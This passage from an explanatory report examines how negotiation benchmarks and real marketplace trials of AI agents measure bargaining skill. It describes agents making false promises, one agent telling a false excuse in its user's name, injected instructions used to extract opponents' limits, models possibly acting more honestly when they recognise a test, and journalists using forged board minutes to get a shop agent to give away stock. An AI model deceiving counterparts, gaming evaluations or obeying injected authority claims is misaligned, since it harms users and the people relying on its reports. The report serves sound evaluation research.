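Promises that the scoring ignores create a similar problem. In another chair sale, Therapist 2.0 offered to include a small cushion, and the buyer agreed to pay $126, although a similar chair cost $120 at the shop. The competition's formula didn't count the cushion for either side, so the seller gained $86 from a sale with only $80 to divide, and the buyer lost $6.

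Another agent's instructions went further, suggesting that it ask for the table for free in return for finding the seller ten other customers, although it had none to provide.

The organisers could have told both sides that only the listed terms had value. This would have made empty promises easier to reject, but it would have ruled out useful side deals. Real negotiators often create value by adding a term neither side had considered at first.

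### Published teaching cases

Negotiation tests often use business-school cases that may be in a model's training data. If that data includes the other side's role description or a teacher's notes on the best deal, the model can appear to infer preferences that it is only recalling. Changing the opponent doesn't fix this if the private preferences stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues took PieArena's scenarios from an MBA negotiation course, so models may already know the solutions. The scores are not evidence that every model did. Without added planning, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 missed a fifth of the available joint value in a job negotiation. A model that remembered the best trade and used it should have done better. GPT-5's nearly perfect result could come from memory, skill or both.

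The same doubt applies to the six-party construction game, which also comes from a teaching exercise. GPT-4's good guesses about the other parties' preferences may have been based on their roles, but its training data might also have included a version of the exercise.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking each model to guess the opponent's priorities before the first message, once with the original case and once with a version that changes the names and wording but keeps the roles and preferences. If the guesses are much better with the original, the model probably remembers the case. If they are equally good, the model can probably infer the priorities from the roles.

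The safest fix is to write new cases and keep them private. Good cases take time to write, and students have to negotiate the new ones to provide a fair comparison with people. Keeping the cases private also prevents other researchers from checking the test. Changing only the numbers in an old case takes less work, but it can accidentally make the case easier, for example by widening the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA).

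### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Points tables, numbered rounds and fictional companies are strong clues. A model that has learned to look honest in evaluations might lie less than it would when negotiating for a real customer, and one that treats the negotiation as a game might bargain harder.

The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. If recognising the test makes models more honest, PieArena's lie rates are too low, and the models may capture more surplus in real use than in the test. A transcript alone can't show whether recognition changed a model's behaviour, because an agent that recognises the test may write the same messages as one that is naturally honest or aggressive.

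An evaluator could get better evidence by running the same preferences and opponents in two forms, one an obvious classroom exercise and the other an ordinary exchange of business emails. A consistent difference in the model's behavior would show that presentation affects it. It wouldn't prove that the model had recognized a test, since people also negotiate differently in a classroom. If the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, that would strengthen this explanation, but the absence of such comments wouldn't rule it out.

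More realistic negotiations are harder to score. Real business emails rarely specify exactly how much each term is worth, so a realistic test would lack the points table that makes scoring reliable. The evaluator could hide the table from the agent and still use it for scoring, but the agent could then lose points for misunderstanding its user's priorities.

### When exploiting an opponent is fair

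Taking advantage of an opponent's weaknesses is part of ordinary bargaining. A buyer who notices that a seller always splits the difference, and so opens with a lower bid, is not cheating. Similarly, if companies use language models that reveal their limits on request, an agent that asks for those limits has a commercial advantage. Excluding this tactic from a test would make vulnerable agents look safer than they are.

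The possible losses are large enough to matter. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit and that one buying agent overspent its budget by $400. Vaccaro and colleagues treat injected instructions as a strategy specific to AI negotiation that developers need to understand so they can use it and defend against it. The agent also won its prize under the competition's rules.

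The opposing view is that the trick bypasses the skill the test is meant to measure. An agent that obtains the opponent's limit through a software flaw doesn't have to work out what the opponent wants, make a persuasive argument or find a good trade. Its advantage could disappear once a developer fixes the flaw. According to Walsh, people would probably recognise the request as inappropriate, so the score would also be a poor guide to how the agent would do against people. Pungas, who benefited from the tactic, calls the weaknesses "vulnerabilities" and argues that commercial systems should be impossible to game this way.

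Both views are reasonable, but they concern different measurements. A successful injection is good evidence that the opponent is unsafe to deploy but weak evidence that the attacker bargains well. Combining the two measurements in one ranking hides this difference, because the attacker moves up for a skill that has little to do with negotiation.

What a test should measure also depends on its purpose. A company choosing an agent to deal with unknown software needs to know how it handles injected instructions, while a company whose agent will negotiate with people mainly needs to know how well it bargains when there are none. An agent's ability to exploit predictable concessions could be relevant to both companies if their real opponents concede in a similar way, but its ability to exploit a scoring rule that ignores a promised cushion is relevant to neither.

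Organisers could run the same tournament twice, first with injected instructions allowed and then with them banned, and publish both rankings. An agent's losses in the first would show how vulnerable it is to injected instructions, and its results in the second would be a better measure of its bargaining. This would double the number of negotiations, and someone would still have to decide which requests count as injected instructions.

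## Whether scores carry over to new opponents, new scenarios and people

A company that picks an agent from one of these rankings will use it to negotiate with new opponents, over new deals and often with people. An agent that scored well can keep doing well under one of these changes but not under another.

| What changes | Example | Why a good score might not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent | The same car sale, with a seller that concedes differently | The agent suited the habits of one opponent |
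| The scenario or language | A rental contract, or the car sale in Italian | The agent knew the case, or is good at only one kind of deal |
| People | A person sells the car | People may refuse a profitable offer as unfair, or try tricks that nobody simulated |
| The stakes | The user has to pay for the car and drive it | Nobody has written the user's preferences into a points table |

A ranking can carry over even if the scores don't. Suppose three agents capture 70%, 60% and 50% of the surplus in a test, but 45%, 40% and 35% with people. The test result is enough to choose the best agent, but a user who expects that agent to capture 70% with people will get only 45%.

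Earlier results are mixed. The ranking in TERMS-Bench hardly changed when the researchers switched to Amazon prices, though the opponent's formulas stayed the same. Lewis and colleagues trained an agent to divide books, hats and balls, and it improved against its training opponent but earned less with people.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Concordia is a simulation program in which characters describe their actions in ordinary language and a language model decides what happens. Participants built agents, and the organisers tested them in scenarios that ranged from negotiation to collective action. The organisers supplied background players as the other characters, so participants couldn't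 tune an agent to its partners.

The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly in scenarios that called for persuasion or for enforcing a norm. A strike shows why these are hard. Suppose ten workers will each gain 50 from a pay rise, but only if at least seven of them strike, and striking costs each striker 20. If the strike succeeds, each striker gains 30, while anyone who kept working gains 50. An agent therefore has to persuade hesitant colleagues to join and make free-riding unattractive. In TERMS-Bench, no argument can change the program's price, so a model could lead that ranking and still have both weaknesses.

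The contest rewarded mutual gain, so it provides little evidence on whether an agent that claims a large share from one opponent would do so with another. Its agents also date from 2024. When the scenario and the other players are both new, a poor result could come from either. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs to test all four combinations of familiar and new scenarios and opponents. If an agent captures 60% when both are familiar, 55% when only the scenario is new, 40% when only the opponent is new and 35% when both are new, the new opponent lowers its share more than the new scenario does.

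### Repeating a test

A result should be repeatable on the same test before we ask whether it carries over to a new one. García and colleagues repeated the study of the six-party construction game and got mixed results. Some newer models did about as well as GPT-4 had, but so, often, did an agent that skipped the conversation. Citing that study, Albayaydh and Zhao warn more generally that results can depend on the model and on how the test software is configured, in ways that make studies hard to compare.

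They had a similar problem with their own software. In free conversation, one of their two models seemed to reach far fewer deals than the other, but they audited the results and found that the program reading the transcripts had misjudged some of them. After the correction, the models succeeded in about 97% and 93% of 30 trials, a difference of one negotiation. When they extended the framework from two parties to three, the success rate was only 4.2%, which they report as a failure of the experiment rather than a finding about the models.

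### One model that knows both sides' secrets

In some simulations, a single model writes the whole conversation, so no negotiator is actually tested. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) built on SOTOPIA to measure the effect of this in *Is this the real life? Is this just fantasy?*. In one version, one model was given both characters' private information and wrote all their lines. In the other, each character had its own model, which was given only that character's private information. The characters were much more successful at achieving their goals when one model wrote everything.

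In the task of finding a mutual friend, a single model writing both characters sees both lists, so it can have one character mention the right name straight away. Two separate agents have to ask, answer and rule people out. In the car sale, the single model knows that both sides would accept any price between 3,000 and 4,000, so neither character needs to probe for the other's limit or risk losing the deal by holding out.

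Training on such scripts doesn't fix this. Zhou, Su and colleagues found that it made conversations seem more natural but hardly improved goal achievement in cooperative scenarios, probably because a model that imitates the scripts learns to name the friend without learning how to find out who it is.

Later work suggests that a model writing both sides of a negotiation benefits from being the only writer, as well as from knowing both sides' secrets. The auction run by Erdogan and colleagues showed that separate, self-interested agents can use full information against each other and lower the total gain. A model that writes both sides has no opponent, so its success is evidence that it can find a good deal, which is only part of what a negotiator has to do.

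### New games and new languages

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, in *The Price of Thought*, had models play three games against copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. The first was the old task of dividing items. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid, and the two have to move objects until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, the players have to agree on which items to keep on a sinking balloon, though they value the items differently.

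The score is the share of games a model finished within the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its results in those games. A model that finishes 60% of its games with an average quality of 90 scores 54. These are some of the English results from October 2025, and all the models now have successors.

| Model | Dividing items | Clean Up | Air Balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 87.9 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
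| GPT-5, reasoning off | 32.3 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Claude 4, reasoning on | 94.4 | 85.5 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4, reasoning off | 90.1 | 81.9 | 26.2 |

With reasoning off, Claude 4 was far ahead of GPT-5 at dividing items but far behind it in the balloon game. An evaluator who had run only one of these games would have been wrong about which model did better in the other. Some of the gap may have little to do with bargaining, because the item game ends at the first formatting mistake, so a low score there can mean that a model didn't follow the required format.

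Reasoning helped many of the models across the languages, though it raised GPT-5's costs by nearly 400%. The open-weight models switched to English in their private reasoning even when negotiating in German or Italian, while the leading commercial models kept to the language of the conversation. The switch could make it harder for an Italian user to check why an agent made a concession, but it doesn't show that the agent bargained worse.

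Translation is also a mild test of transfer. The researchers translated only the prompts and kept the items, grids and values the same in all three languages. Each model played itself, so any habit that a language brings out, such as being more polite in Italian, affected both sides equally.

### People, language models and a Bayesian program

On transfer to people, the most carefully matched comparison is *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), by Qian, Zhu and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then replayed the same 144 games with language models and with a program written for the task.

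Each of the three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of any other colour is private and lies between $0.10 and $1.00. On each of nine turns, one player offers some chips of one colour for some of another, and either of the other two can accept. The players do not talk to each other. The human players played for money and earned $12.24 on average, including $4 for taking part.

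The program starts with a range of possible values that the other players might place on the chips, and uses Bayesian reasoning to rule some out as it gets more information. If it offers five green chips for five red ones and another player accepts, it concludes that red is worth less than $0.50 to that player. It then proposes whichever trade has the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian program earned the highest total surplus in every version of the game, reaching 74% of the theoretical maximum in the simplest one. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly worse. Prompting the models to compare several proposals before choosing one made no significant difference.

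People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other models usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave, and the others often refused.

The same total can hide this. Suppose Ana values red chips at $0.80 each and Ben at $0.30, and Ana wants five of Ben's.

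| Ana offers | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 green chips | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 5 green chips | $1.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 7 green chips | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

The first offer resembles the Bayesian program's style, the second resembles people's, and the third resembles the language models'. If all the players are alike, Ben is as generous to Ana when he makes the offer as she was to him, and the total doesn't change. If the players differ, he might be less generous than she was.

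No game combined different kinds of player. The published version, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes the totals as comparable "within their groups", and the result extends no further. GPT-4o's score doesn't predict what it would earn from people, and the Bayesian program's lead might shrink against them. The program assumes that others accept any trade that profits them. If someone refused to give five red chips for three green ones because the offer looked unfair, the program would overestimate how much that person values red.

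The game also suggests that scores may not carry over to new scenarios. Two newer lightweight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't make even basic profitable trades in it, although versions of both later passed PieArena's screening.

### Offers to people and offers to machines

An agent may also behave differently if it believes the other side is a person. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount, but people may reject low offers, and human proposers usually offer 40% to 50%.

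Six models proposed splits of sums from $10 to $10,000. The prompt described the responder as either a person or an AI model, and had the model either play for itself or advise a human user. The next table shows how much the offer changed, in percentage points, when the prompt described the responder as a person. The last column is calculated from the published regression.

| Model | Average offer | Change when playing for itself | Change when advising a user |
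|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +10.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +15.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | −7.5 | −39.7 |

Across both situations, four of the six models offered people more, and Gemma offered them less. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for politeness has over-corrected some of the models. They estimate that all six gave up a large part of what they could have earned, and a larger part when the responder was human.

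But an agent that bargains for a user is closer to the case in the last column, where the extra generosity nearly disappears for three of the four models. Only DeepSeek and the larger Llama offered people much more in that case. The results therefore don't support a general claim that language models are more generous to people, even for these six models.

The "person" was also only a word in the prompt, so nobody was there to reject Gemma's low offers. The models had one move and no conversation, and most of them are small enough to run on a laptop. Still, the experiment shows that an evaluator should use the same words every time to tell agents who the opponent is, because a score against an opponent described as a machine may not hold against one described as a person.

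PieArena tested GPT-5 against MBA students, who did worse than the model when negotiating a single price and about as well in a job negotiation. No other model faced the students, so it is unknown whether the models would rank the same against people.

### Agents that trade real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in an office marketplace in December 2025. Each agent interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes, then traded without further help on a budget of $100. From more than 500 listed items, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

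Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and participants didn't know which one would count. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. This random assignment makes the experiment valuable because the same person with the same items could have a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another.

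For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at picking which deals to pursue.

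This is good evidence that a stronger model can keep its advantage when the goods are real. But it covers only two models, both from one developer and far apart in ability, and every opponent was another Claude model. It can't show whether a lead of a few points in a ranking would give a model any advantage in such a market.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. With so few people, the true share who prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%, which means that many participants may have noticed a difference.

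Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic didn't assign aggression at random in either group. Instructions did separate the best agents from the worst in the MIT competition, but every agent there ran on the same model, and participants wrote detailed strategies. People in the marketplace mostly asked for a certain tone, such as that of an exasperated cowboy. These results suggest that asking an agent to be tough does little, but giving it a detailed strategy may still help a lot.

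The agents also made mistakes that scores would not show. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Another apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home, which in a real sale is a false statement made in the user's name.

### Learning what the user wants

Nearly all the tests in earlier sections give the agent its user's preferences as exact numbers. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how much an agent can find out about those preferences for itself. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor so that everyone would go home with a book they'd enjoy.

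The participants also ranked ten books, which makes 45 pairs. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a weak basis for a negotiation. If one book is worth 8 to the user and another is worth 5, a perfectly informed agent always picks the first and gets 8. An agent that is right 61% of the time gets 0.61 × 8 + 0.39 × 5 = 6.83 on average. Guessing gets 6.5 on average, so the agent achieves only 22% of the improvement that perfect information would bring.

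Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their users. It then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

A ranking based on points tables leaves out this source of loss. An agent that captures 5% more surplus in a test could be the worse choice if it asks its user poorer questions. Test designers could include this by giving the agent a short interview with its user instead of the points table and using the table only for scoring, as *Project Swap* did with the ranked books.

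### The shop that gave away its stock

An agent is also safer trading with other agents than with people who are out to have fun. Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. The December update to *Project Vend* (2025) adds that the shop lost money over time and that employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

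Anthropic then moved the experiment to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, which published its own account that December. According to PYMNTS's summary in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists tried to sway the agent in a Slack channel and twice got it to cut all its prices to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged board minutes suspending the authority of its supervisor, another AI agent. The agent also approved a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

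The shop accepted deals far worse than its BATNA, which was to keep the goods. Leading models almost never do this in TERMS-Bench. The models and tasks differ, so the contrast doesn't measure how much worse agents do with people. But it suggests a gap in the programmed test, where the agent's limit is a number that nobody disputes. The journalists attacked the agent's reasons for having a limit and the authority of whoever had set it, rather than haggling over the limit itself. There were also dozens of them, so they could try different approaches until one worked.

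Newer models may resist these tricks. An evaluator could check by adding forged documents and false claims of authority to a test with a computed payoff, though people would presumably invent other tricks.

### What a convincing study would need

To show that scores carry over to people, a study would have to follow the same agents from the test to the real thing. It would need:

- at least ten agents, with their models and instructions fixed before the second stage
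- opponents and scenarios that the developers had never seen, varied separately
- people on the other side, in both roles, assigned at random and paid according to the result
- limits known to the researchers, so that a program can compute each side's surplus, including for failed talks
- real goods or contracts in at least some negotiations.

None of the studies described here does all of this. *Project Deal* used real goods and random assignment, but it tested only two models, and none of its agents bargained with a person. PieArena computed payoffs and included human participants, but it tested only one model against them.

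Cost is probably the main reason. With ten agents, the rank correlation between the test and the results with people must be about 0.65 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Measuring each agent precisely enough is harder still. In PieArena's job negotiation, the split between two equally matched models had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. If results with people vary as much, distinguishing two agents whose true shares differ by 5 points would take about 490 negotiations per agent, or 4,900 for all ten. The two PieArena experiments with students used 108 sessions in their main analyses.

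A smaller study could still test whether a large gap between models carries over to negotiations with people. Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini-high were 22 points apart in PieArena's negotiations over several issues. About 30 negotiations with people for each model would be enough to detect a gap of 20 points. If the gap disappeared, there would be little reason to trust the smaller gaps between mid-ranked models.
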